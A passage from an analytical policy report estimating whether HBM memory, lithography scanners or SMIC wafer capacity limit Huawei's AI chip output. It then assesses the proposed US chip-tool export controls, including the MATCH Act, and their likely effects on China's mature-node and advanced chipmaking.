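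Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. Downing (2026) reported on 25 November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei would struggle to finish 240,000 950DTs in the last weeks of the year unless CXMT had already been quietly supplying it.

### Packaging failures waste memory

Packaging has a smaller effect on output, mainly through the HBM lost in failed packages. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work, and its estimate of Huawei's remaining stockpile shows how much this matters:

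1. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks of 16 gigabytes each. If Huawei got 80% of them, it had about 166 million gigabytes.
2. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. With a fifth of packages failing, these used up about 122 million gigabytes.
3. The remaining 45 million gigabytes would be enough for 350,000 more 910Cs if every package worked, or 280,000 at an 80% yield.

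With a packaging yield of 95% throughout, the same stockpile would have left enough HBM for about 475,000. Better packaging can therefore stretch the HBM supply considerably, but it cannot replace HBM. Packaging may become a tighter limit later. Epoch AI expects Huawei to get most of a planned fourfold increase in performance by 2028 from larger dies and more dies per package, which would make each packaging failure more expensive.

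### The estimate of several million wafers

The American Enterprise Institute reached a more alarming conclusion about logic dies in April 2026. It started with the immersion scanners that Chinese customers bought in 2024, about 90 of the 129 that ASML sold worldwide. Most were NXT:1980 models, which can expose at least 275 wafers an hour. Running for all 8,760 hours of the year, one scanner would expose wafers about 2.4 million times, and 90 would do so about 217 million times.

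The institute concluded that the 90 scanners could support several million 7nm-class wafer starts, meaning wafers that enter production. It did not show the final calculation, but the result can be checked against its other figures. A 7nm chip has 80 lithography steps, about a dozen of which are repeated, so it takes roughly 92 to 116 exposures. If immersion scanners made every exposure, 217 million passes would be enough for 1.9 to 2.4 million wafers.

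The 90 machines could process 3 million wafers a year only if each wafer needed no more than about 72 immersion exposures. That is plausible, because simpler scanners can print the coarser layers. But the figure also assumes that the immersion scanners never stop for maintenance or wait for wafers, which is much less plausible. At half the theoretical speed, they could process about 1 million wafers a year if they printed every layer, or about 2 million if each wafer needed only 50 immersion exposures.

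"Several million" is therefore probably too high, but even 1 million wafers would be more than SMIC can process. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, or 540,000 a year. One year's scanner purchases could cover all of that capacity, provided SMIC had enough of every other tool.

### From 1.6 million dies back to scanners

The calculation can also start with Huawei's target:

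scanners = dies × exposures per wafer / (working dies per wafer × exposures per scanner per year)

Public sources give a reasonable value or range for each input:

- **Die size.** Epoch AI gives about 400mm² for each compute die in the Ascend 950 and 665mm² for those in the 910C. A 300mm wafer holds about 143 of the smaller dies or 80 of the larger, after allowing for waste at the edge.
- **Yield.** Epoch AI uses an example in which 70% of Huawei's 137mm² phone processors work. With the same density of random defects, 35% of 400mm² dies and 18% of 665mm² dies would work. For comparison, TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production* relayed a reported yield of 20% for Cambricon's AI chips.
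- **Exposures.** A round figure of 100 per wafer lies within the range of 92 to 116. It is deliberately high, because it assumes that immersion scanners print every layer.
- **Speed.** A scanner makes 1.2 million exposures a year, half the American Enterprise Institute's ceiling.

With the smaller die, each wafer yields about 50 working dies, so the target requires 32,000 wafers and 3.2 million exposures. Three scanners could make them. The table changes one input at a time, except in the last row:

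| Case | Wafers a year | Scanners needed |
|---|---|---|
| 400mm² die, 35% yield, 100 exposures, 1.2 million exposures per scanner | 32,000 | 2.7 |
| 50 immersion exposures per wafer | 32,000 | 1.3 |
| 116 immersion exposures per wafer | 32,000 | 3.1 |
| 20% yield | 56,000 | 4.7 |
| 3 million dies, as in Epoch AI's estimate | 60,000 | 5.0 |
| Scanners half as productive | 32,000 | 5.3 |
| 665mm² die, with its 18% yield | 114,000 | 9.5 |
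| 3 million dies of 665mm², 116 exposures, scanners half as productive | 214,000 | 41 |

Die size has the largest effect because it changes both how many dies fit on a wafer and what share of them work. Making the die 66% larger more than triples the number of wafers needed for the same number of working dies, which helps explain why Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950. On these assumptions, a wafer of 400mm² dies produces about 20,000mm² of working silicon, compared with about 9,300mm² for a wafer of 665mm² dies.

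Even in the last row, the scanners needed are fewer than half of the 90 that Chinese companies bought in 2024, and about 14% of the roughly 300 in China that can do 7nm work. Scanner time is very unlikely to limit Huawei's output of AI chips in 2026.

### Does SMIC have enough 7nm wafers?

A fab with plenty of scanners can still produce too few wafers if it lacks other tools or skilled staff. Estimates of China's advanced capacity differ by a factor of two or more. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relayed a Nikkei report in February that the whole country was making fewer than 20,000, presumably also per month. The first figure is for capacity and the second for output, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

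The difference matters because other products need these wafers too. With the die sizes and yields above, Epoch AI's 1.5 million Ascends would take about 8,700 wafers a month, or fewer if some dies still came from TSMC. Another 30 million single-die phone processors a year for Huawei would take about 8,000 more wafers a month, and its newest phone processors use two dies each. SMIC could easily supply all of this at 60,000 wafers a month, but at 20,000 it would have almost nothing left for other customers.

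Wafers seem to be tight for smaller customers such as Cambricon, which reportedly wanted to make about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, up from 142,000 in 2025. According to TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025), competition for SMIC's 7nm lines could sharply limit that growth. Cambricon may therefore be limited by its supply of logic dies, even though Huawei is limited by memory.

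Slow production makes any shortage worse. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cited a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC's wafers take about eight months to become finished Ascend processors, compared with three months for similar TSMC chips. At that pace, capacity that SMIC adds late in 2026 can only raise output in 2027.

### When more scanners would matter

If each advanced wafer needs 100 immersion exposures, one scanner can process about 1,000 wafers a month. According to the Nikkei report, China wants to reach 100,000 wafers a month within one or two years, which would take about 100 scanners, or a third of the capable machines in the country. Some of Nikkei's sources described a further goal of adding another 500,000 a month by 2030. That would take 500 more scanners, far more than China has, or 250 if each wafer needed only 50 immersion exposures.

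AI chips alone would require far fewer scanners. In an optimistic case for 2030, Epoch AI supposes that China makes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year. An Ascend 950 has about half the performance of an H100, so Huawei would need 24 to 36 million chips like the 950, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 wafers a month. The existing fleet could print these wafers if chipmakers dedicated about 80 to 120 scanners to them and kept those scanners running.

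New scanners therefore matter more for later growth than for current output. With more of them, Chinese companies could make more AI chips, phone chips and 28nm chips without taking machines from one to supply another. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) said in July that Huawei was close to making advanced AI chips "by the millions". Its scanner figures suggest that lithography would allow this, but Huawei also needs memory for those chips.

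The memory shortage should ease. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis estimates in which CXMT's wafers for HBM rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Nvidia would then have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from domestic supply in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte would rise from 2.7 times Huawei's to about 9 times. Huawei could respond by pairing more logic with each gigabyte, but SMIC's wafer output could then become the bottleneck.

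Lithography already limits the quality of China's chips. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) lists lithography equipment and memory among the hard bottlenecks. This is consistent with the scanner calculations, because Chinese fabs have enough immersion scanners to print many 7nm-class dies but no EUV scanners to print better ones.

### Tools that could move from 28nm to AI chips

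The most important link between mature-node growth and AI is that both can use the same tools. Nexchip's new phase at Hefei might need five or six immersion scanners. Those scanners could instead support about 5,500 7nm wafers a month, enough for 3.3 million Ascend 950 dies a year, which is twice Huawei's reported 2026 target. A chipmaker using the scanners this way would still need the other tools and the skills for 7nm.

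There is strong evidence that mature-node capacity can technically be used for advanced chips, since SMIC makes 7nm chips with the same kind of scanner that 28nm fabs buy. There is also reasonable evidence that companies move from mature-node to advanced production. TrendForce, citing Nikkei, described Hua Hong, long a mature-node foundry, as joining the advanced push under pressure from central and local governments. The evidence that particular imported tools have moved is weak. Patel and colleagues mention "possible diversion" of more than $30 billion of imported equipment but do not identify the machines.

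Moving another scanner to 7nm probably adds few AI chips now, because it does not produce any HBM. It would add more if CXMT expanded as planned.

### Interposers and power chips

AI systems use older-node parts, but there is little evidence that a shortage of them limits output. If each of the 1.5 million Ascends in Epoch AI's figure needed a 2,500mm² silicon interposer, and each 300mm wafer yielded 20 interposers, Huawei would need 75,000 wafers a year, or about 6,250 a month. That is just over 1% of SMIC's total capacity and 11% of Nexchip's new phase.

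The interposer size is an assumption, and some packages may use small bridges instead, which would need much less silicon. Power chips would add to the total. Even if true demand were several times higher, Chinese fabs could meet it by giving up some less urgent work. Another 28nm fab would make these parts cheaper and easier to get, but would not increase Ascend output while HBM is in short supply.

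### Revenue and skills

Mature-node sales also give a foundry money to spend on advanced production. SMIC's revenue rose 36.1% from a year earlier to $3.006 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and its net profit more than tripled to $479 million, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute values the 90 scanners that Chinese companies bought in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion. At those prices, SMIC's second-quarter profit would pay for six to eight similar machines.

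It is much harder to show that this money leads to more AI chips. SMIC's published revenue combines old and new nodes, and state funds would probably pay for advanced lines even if mature ones made no profit. Causation also runs partly in the other direction, because demand for AI hardware has raised SMIC's sales of older chips.

Engineers at a 28nm fab learn to run immersion scanners, control defects and keep tools working for months, all of which they would need to do at 7nm. But Hua Hong's reliance on SMIC for a 7nm-class process suggests that mature-node experience is not enough. Working fabs also help China's toolmakers. According to the Nikkei report, Chinese companies test new equipment and materials on a working production line at the memory maker JHICC. Those trials could eventually matter more for AI than the fab's own chips, especially if they improve the tools that CXMT needs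 for HBM.

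## Would the proposed wider bans stop the growth?

Only one of the four main proposals for wider controls, a ban on all tools for 300mm wafers, would probably stop most growth at 28nm and above, and it might work for only a few years. A ban on immersion scanners would have little effect on mature-node growth, because China already has enough of these machines for far more 28nm production than its companies plan. The scanner ban could do more to limit AI chips towards the end of the decade. Congressional negotiators have put a version of it, the MATCH Act, into the annual defence bill.

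### Which nodes each proposal would reach

| Proposal | Tools it would block | Nodes it would reach | What Chinese fabs could still buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country-wide ban on immersion scanners | All immersion scanners | About 40nm and below | Dry scanners and most other tools |
| Country-wide ban on 300mm tools | Every tool that can process a 300mm wafer | Most production at 90nm and below | Tools for 200mm wafers |
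| Thresholds based on capability | Scanners that could make advanced chips, perhaps after upgrades | Depends on the threshold | Less capable scanners and most other tools |
| US rules for allied companies | Foreign versions of whatever US rules cover | Every node at listed fabs, few at unlisted ones | Unlisted fabs could buy most mature-node tools |

A dry scanner can print a pitch (the distance from one line to the next) of about 116nm in one exposure, so it handles 55nm and 65nm processes easily. The tightest wires of a 40nm process have a pitch of about 120nm, which is close to the dry limit, and foundries normally use immersion scanners for them. At 28nm, a fab without immersion scanners would need double patterning, which makes a fine pattern from coarser printing. Production would be slower and more expensive, but still possible.

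McGuire and the House Select Committee on the CCP want to control every tool capable of processing 300mm wafers. Advanced fabs use only this size, so the rule would cover all their equipment without anyone having to judge what each tool is for. McGuire also wants the rule to restrict older chips. He wrote that most fabs at 90nm and below use 300mm tools, and that 90nm is roughly the limit of what China's own toolmakers can support. Hua Hong earns most of its revenue from 300mm wafers, so the ban would also restrict its growth in microcontrollers and power chips. This is the only one of the four proposals that would stop an unlisted 28nm fab from buying ordinary deposition tools. BIS would have to define "capable" carefully, because some tools can process either wafer size.

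McGuire also proposed a narrower country-wide control on the tools in 3B993 and 3B994. He said these entries include all DUV lithography tools, but they cover only some immersion scanners and no dry ones.

The American Enterprise Institute would define controlled scanners by measurable properties, including wavelength, lens aperture and overlay. In theory, an overlay threshold could distinguish immersion scanners that can make advanced chips from those that can make only mature ones. If a fab can accept an overlay error of 10% of the line width, the limit is 2nm for the 20nm lines of a 7nm chip and 4.5nm for the 45nm lines of a 28nm chip. A scanner with an overlay of 4nm would then be accurate enough for the 28nm chip but not the 7nm chip.

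ASML's NXT:1980i is far more accurate than that, at 1.6nm. ASML could use the gap only by selling a deliberately worse machine, which the owner might later improve with used parts. The institute wants to restrict scanners that could make advanced chips after refurbishment, so its thresholds would probably cover nearly every immersion scanner. It would later extend the controls to important components, since a buyer might otherwise import a scanner in pieces.

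The fourth proposal changes who must obey US rules. McGuire would suspend the exemption for 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, and restore it for each country that matches US controls. He compares this with how the United States built its export-control coalition against Russia in 2022. The American Enterprise Institute would use such rules only as a last resort, after trying diplomacy. If today's lists stayed the same, a Footnote 5 fab would lose Dutch and Japanese tools for every node, but an unlisted 28nm fab could still buy most of what it needs.

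### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. It combines a scanner ban with pressure on allied governments. Both original versions gave allies 150 days to match US restrictions, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The House version soon became milder, so the clearest comparison is between the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026):

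| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days, with one extension of up to 90 | 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 |
| Tools under country-wide control | All immersion scanners, most of 3B993, tools for through-silicon vias, cryogenic etchers, cobalt deposition tools, and tools that already need a licence for all of China | 3B001, 3B002, immersion scanners, and tools already under a country-wide presumption of denial |
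| Licence policy for those tools | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Companies and fabs under the strictest controls | Advanced-node fabs, SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei, their affiliates and partners, and all Chinese toolmakers | Advanced-node fabs, all Chinese toolmakers, and SMIC, CXMT and YMTC where US end-user controls already applied |
| Servicing | Licence needed, with a policy of denial | Licence needed |
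| End date | None | Five years after enactment |

The House substitute covers scanners by using an entry from 3B993 without one of its conditions, apparently the overlay range. The entry would then apply to any immersion scanner with a resolution of 45nm or finer, even an old and inaccurate one. The substitute leaves out the deposition and etching tools in 3B993, though officials could add them after an annual review.

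Both versions exempt existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and run, such as Samsung's. Both also require a licence to service a listed tool anywhere in the country. ASML would therefore need permission to repair an immersion scanner in an ordinary 28nm fab, and under the Senate bill it would not get that permission.

If an ally doesn't act in time, the Commerce Department must extend US controls to that country's tools, directly or by restricting the American components inside them. But an ally can satisfy either version with policies that have the "same practical effect" as the US controls. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute might use that phrase to accept a licensing system the sponsors consider too weak.

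The Senate bill's list of companies matters more for mature-node growth than its scanner ban. It would bar nearly every American or allied tool from any fab that SMIC or Hua Hong owns, whatever the fab makes. An SMIC fab making 180nm power chips could no longer import a simple deposition chamber, while Nexchip, which the bill does not name, could still buy that chamber for its 40nm lines. The House substitute does not name Hua Hong or Huawei, so Hua Hong's mature fabs would be largely exempt from these restrictions.

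In June, the bill's House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered another version as an amendment to the defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept the 240 days and the five-year limit. It also required officials to consult allies when choosing which tools to control, and let them report to Congress confidentially.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

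On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill included the MATCH Act and that the House could vote that week. McGuire told them that negotiators had softened the original act, but that the new version would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy.

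Just before the text appeared, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego called the proposal too broad and said it might miss the defence bill and slip to 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The proposal's inclusion in the bill makes that delay less likely, but both chambers still have to pass the bill and the president has to sign it. Semafor reported that the White House opposed the MATCH Act and two related bills on AI chips, but Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a package of chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

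### Supporters and opponents

The sponsors want to slow China's advanced chipmaking and stop allied companies from taking business that American companies must refuse. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, said the bill would help ensure that the next decade's growth in chipmaking happens in the United States and allied countries, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America's chip making leadership*. His argument covers mature chips as well as AI. *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, a summary from the office of Rep. Goodlander, another sponsor, presents the deadlines as leverage for diplomats.

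The sponsors also distrust the Commerce Department's discretion. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* described the bill as an attempt to write export controls into law. A requirement in a statute is much harder to suspend than a BIS rule, which a president can suspend during trade talks, as happened to the Affiliates Rule after six weeks.

McGuire argues that country-wide rules leave fewer chances for diversion and that years of negotiation have not closed the gap between US and allied controls. The American Enterprise Institute expects that, without action, Huawei will be able to print huge numbers of advanced dies. It accepts that wider controls would reduce ASML's revenue and cause friction with the Netherlands.

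The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington setting export policy for Dutch companies. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that it should not do so, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). He was working with the European Commission, Germany and France, and planned talks in Washington in the week the text appeared. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

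People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, quoted Šefčovič to support Beijing's case that the bill violates other countries' sovereignty. A joint decision by the allies would satisfy the European objection, but Beijing would oppose the controls whoever imposed them.

ASML publicly opposed the MATCH Act on 9 December, fearing knock-on effects across the chip industry (Boero, 2026, *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions*).

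### Lost revenue for research

Toolmakers fund research largely from sales, so losing Chinese customers could slow the development of their next machines. IO+ says ASML could lose up to $9 billion in annual sales to China, well above the usually cited $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue. If ASML spent 15% of its revenue on research and cut that spending in proportion, a $9 billion loss would reduce its research budget by about $1.35 billion a year.

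The actual loss would probably be smaller for now, because immersion scanners are likely to be in short supply in 2027 and 2028 and ASML could sell many of the machines to other customers. A sudden ban in 2024, when China bought 70% of them, would have caused a much larger loss. ASML's EUV business has grown without any Chinese customers, which also gives some support to this argument.

A 300mm ban would cost toolmakers far more. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in 2024, more than five times what they spent on immersion scanners. Not all of that was for 300mm tools. Most of the loss would fall on companies other than ASML. McGuire testified that the three American toolmakers sold more than $20 billion in tools to China that year, and that each major toolmaker got about 40% of its revenue there. Other customers could not quickly replace that much demand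 for deposition and etching tools.

Earlier controls offer little guidance on a loss of this size, because sales to China rose while they took effect.

### Faster Chinese substitution

A ban would give Chinese fabs a reason to try domestic tools that they now avoid. @lithos_graphein, the lithography engineer who opposes the MATCH Act, points out that Nikon makes immersion scanners as good as ASML's but still cannot get them into advanced fabs. The engineer thinks the best way to keep out a Chinese competitor is to continue selling China some ASML machines. Moolenaar, by contrast, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing will use the machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out.

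The case of the memory maker JHICC, also called Fujian Jinhua, supports parts of both arguments. The first Trump administration put the company on the Entity List in 2018. McGuire wrote that it nearly went out of business, so losing access to American tools can do serious damage quickly. Eight years later, it is still operating, and Chinese companies reportedly test their own equipment and materials on its working line, which helps the industry that the controls were meant to hold back.

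Chinese scanners could also replace ASML's more easily at 28nm than at 7nm, which is more demanding. Chinese immersion scanners are already in trials at 28nm, and a ban would probably speed up their adoption there first. The ban's effect on mature-node growth is therefore the least likely to last. China has long planned to make its own scanners and would probably keep developing them without a ban, but fabs that could no longer buy from ASML would use the domestic machines more, giving engineers more experience with them.

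Both versions of the MATCH Act take Chinese progress into account when officials consider adding further tools. Under the Senate bill, a Chinese tool would count as comparable only if advanced chipmakers outside China were at least as willing to use it as the market leader's tool. Chinese toolmakers would also have to meet 75% of current demand from the restricted countries. A tool could be good enough for a 28nm fab years before it met either test.

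### Chinese retaliation

China can punish both the countries that impose controls and the companies that obey them. IO+ expects that China may limit exports of critical raw materials. China's State Council also issued regulations on 7 April 2026 that allow countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial. IO+ wrote that companies could face heavy penalties if they break contracts in order to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML's maintenance contracts would be especially exposed, because obeying a US servicing ban could mean breaking Chinese law.

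Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade deal, which suggests that Beijing's threat to retaliate is credible and that Washington has been willing to trade away a control when keeping it would do enough harm. Putting controls in a statute would make them harder to trade away. That might discourage Beijing from retaliating to win a reversal, but it would also leave U.S. diplomats with less to offer if Beijing retaliated anyway.

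### Shortages of ordinary chips

Almost 60% of the mature-node fabs that started production worldwide between 2023 and 2025 were in China, according to a Reuters figure that McGuire cites. A ban on new tools would remove much of the expected growth in supply, but it would not close any of the existing Chinese fabs.

A 300mm ban could slow growth a lot. Suppose mature capacity would otherwise grow by 6% a year, with 70% of that growth in China. If the ban stopped all the Chinese growth and nobody replaced it, worldwide growth would fall to about 2% a year.

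This objection is stronger than it would have been in late 2024, because foundries now have much less idle capacity to make up for a ban. The sponsors want companies to build the missing fabs outside China, and the tools that China could no longer buy would help. But a new fab takes years to finish, and TSMC and Samsung are cutting 200mm capacity, a type that a 300mm ban would not cover.

An immersion ban carries less risk of general shortages because it would not affect the tools for 55nm and older chips. The Senate's servicing rules could pose a greater risk because they might reduce output from existing fabs. SMIC sells mostly to customers in China, so those customers would bear most of the immediate effect of lost output from its fabs, although their products also go abroad.

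### Scanners already in China

China's stock of imported scanners greatly weakens a ban at 28nm. If one scanner can support 10,000 28nm wafers a month, 50 of the 343 imported machines could support 500,000, about as much as SMIC's capacity at all nodes. Companies would have to sell or reassign some scanners. The MATCH Act would require licences for transfers inside China, but foreign governments would struggle to enforce this when both companies are Chinese.

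The bill's deadlines could also give Chinese companies time to add to their stock of scanners. At the recent rate of about 90 NXT:1980i scanners a year, they would receive about 37 more during the 150 days in the Senate version, or 59 during the 240 days in the House version. If each scanner supports about 1,000 7nm wafers a month, 59 could support about 59,000, close to the 60,000 a month that SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to reach in 2026. However, ASML may not have that many scanners to sell, and SMIC would also need every other kind of chipmaking tool.

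Earlier rounds of controls make this concern realistic. McGuire wrote that China bought only 15 to 20 immersion scanners a year in 2021 and 2022, before the surge. The American Enterprise Institute blames slow Dutch action for giving Chinese companies about two years to stockpile. But delay was only part of the problem, because purchases of the NXT:1980i barely changed after the Netherlands began requiring a licence in September 2024. Requiring a licence does not reduce sales if the government keeps approving them. The Dutch government could limit a last rush of purchases by refusing licences while Congress and the allies negotiate.

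### AI chips and mature chips call for different rules

| Proposal | Effect on AI chips | Effect on growth at 28nm and above |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion ban | Small at first, possibly large by about 2030 | Small, and limited to 28nm and 40nm |
| 300mm ban | Large, because it would restrict both logic and memory | Large for several years |
| Capability thresholds | Close to an immersion ban if they cover the NXT:1980i | Small |
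| US rules for allied companies, with today's lists | Moderate at listed fabs | Small at unlisted fabs |

A ban on immersion scanners would take years to limit the number of AI chips, because the scanners already in China could print about three times as many advanced wafers as the country reportedly aims to make in the next year or two. The ban would matter more for the reported goal of adding 500,000 wafers a month by 2030. Restrictions on servicing the scanners could limit chip numbers sooner.

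Restricting memory tools could affect AI output sooner, since HBM is the main shortage. Suspending the allied exemption alone would still let Japanese toolmakers sell CXMT many tools from Japan, because CXMT is not on the Entity List and the broader foreign direct product rule applies only to Footnote 5 companies. The MATCH Act would address this by covering CXMT's advanced fabs directly. The Senate bill also covers tools for the through-silicon vias that HBM needs. Those provisions may slow AI chips more in the next two years than the scanner ban, which gets most of the attention.

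To stop mature-node growth, a government would have to restrict common deposition, etching and cleaning tools, as well as dry scanners. A 300mm ban would do this, though fabs could still finish projects for which they already had the tools. After that, new 300mm lines would depend on Chinese equipment, which in late 2026 could support volume production only at about 90nm. A ban that began in 2027 would hold back 28nm growth for about two years if Chinese immersion scanners became reliable at 28nm by 2029 and Chinese inspection tools kept up. Foreign toolmakers might never win back the Chinese customers they lost in that time.
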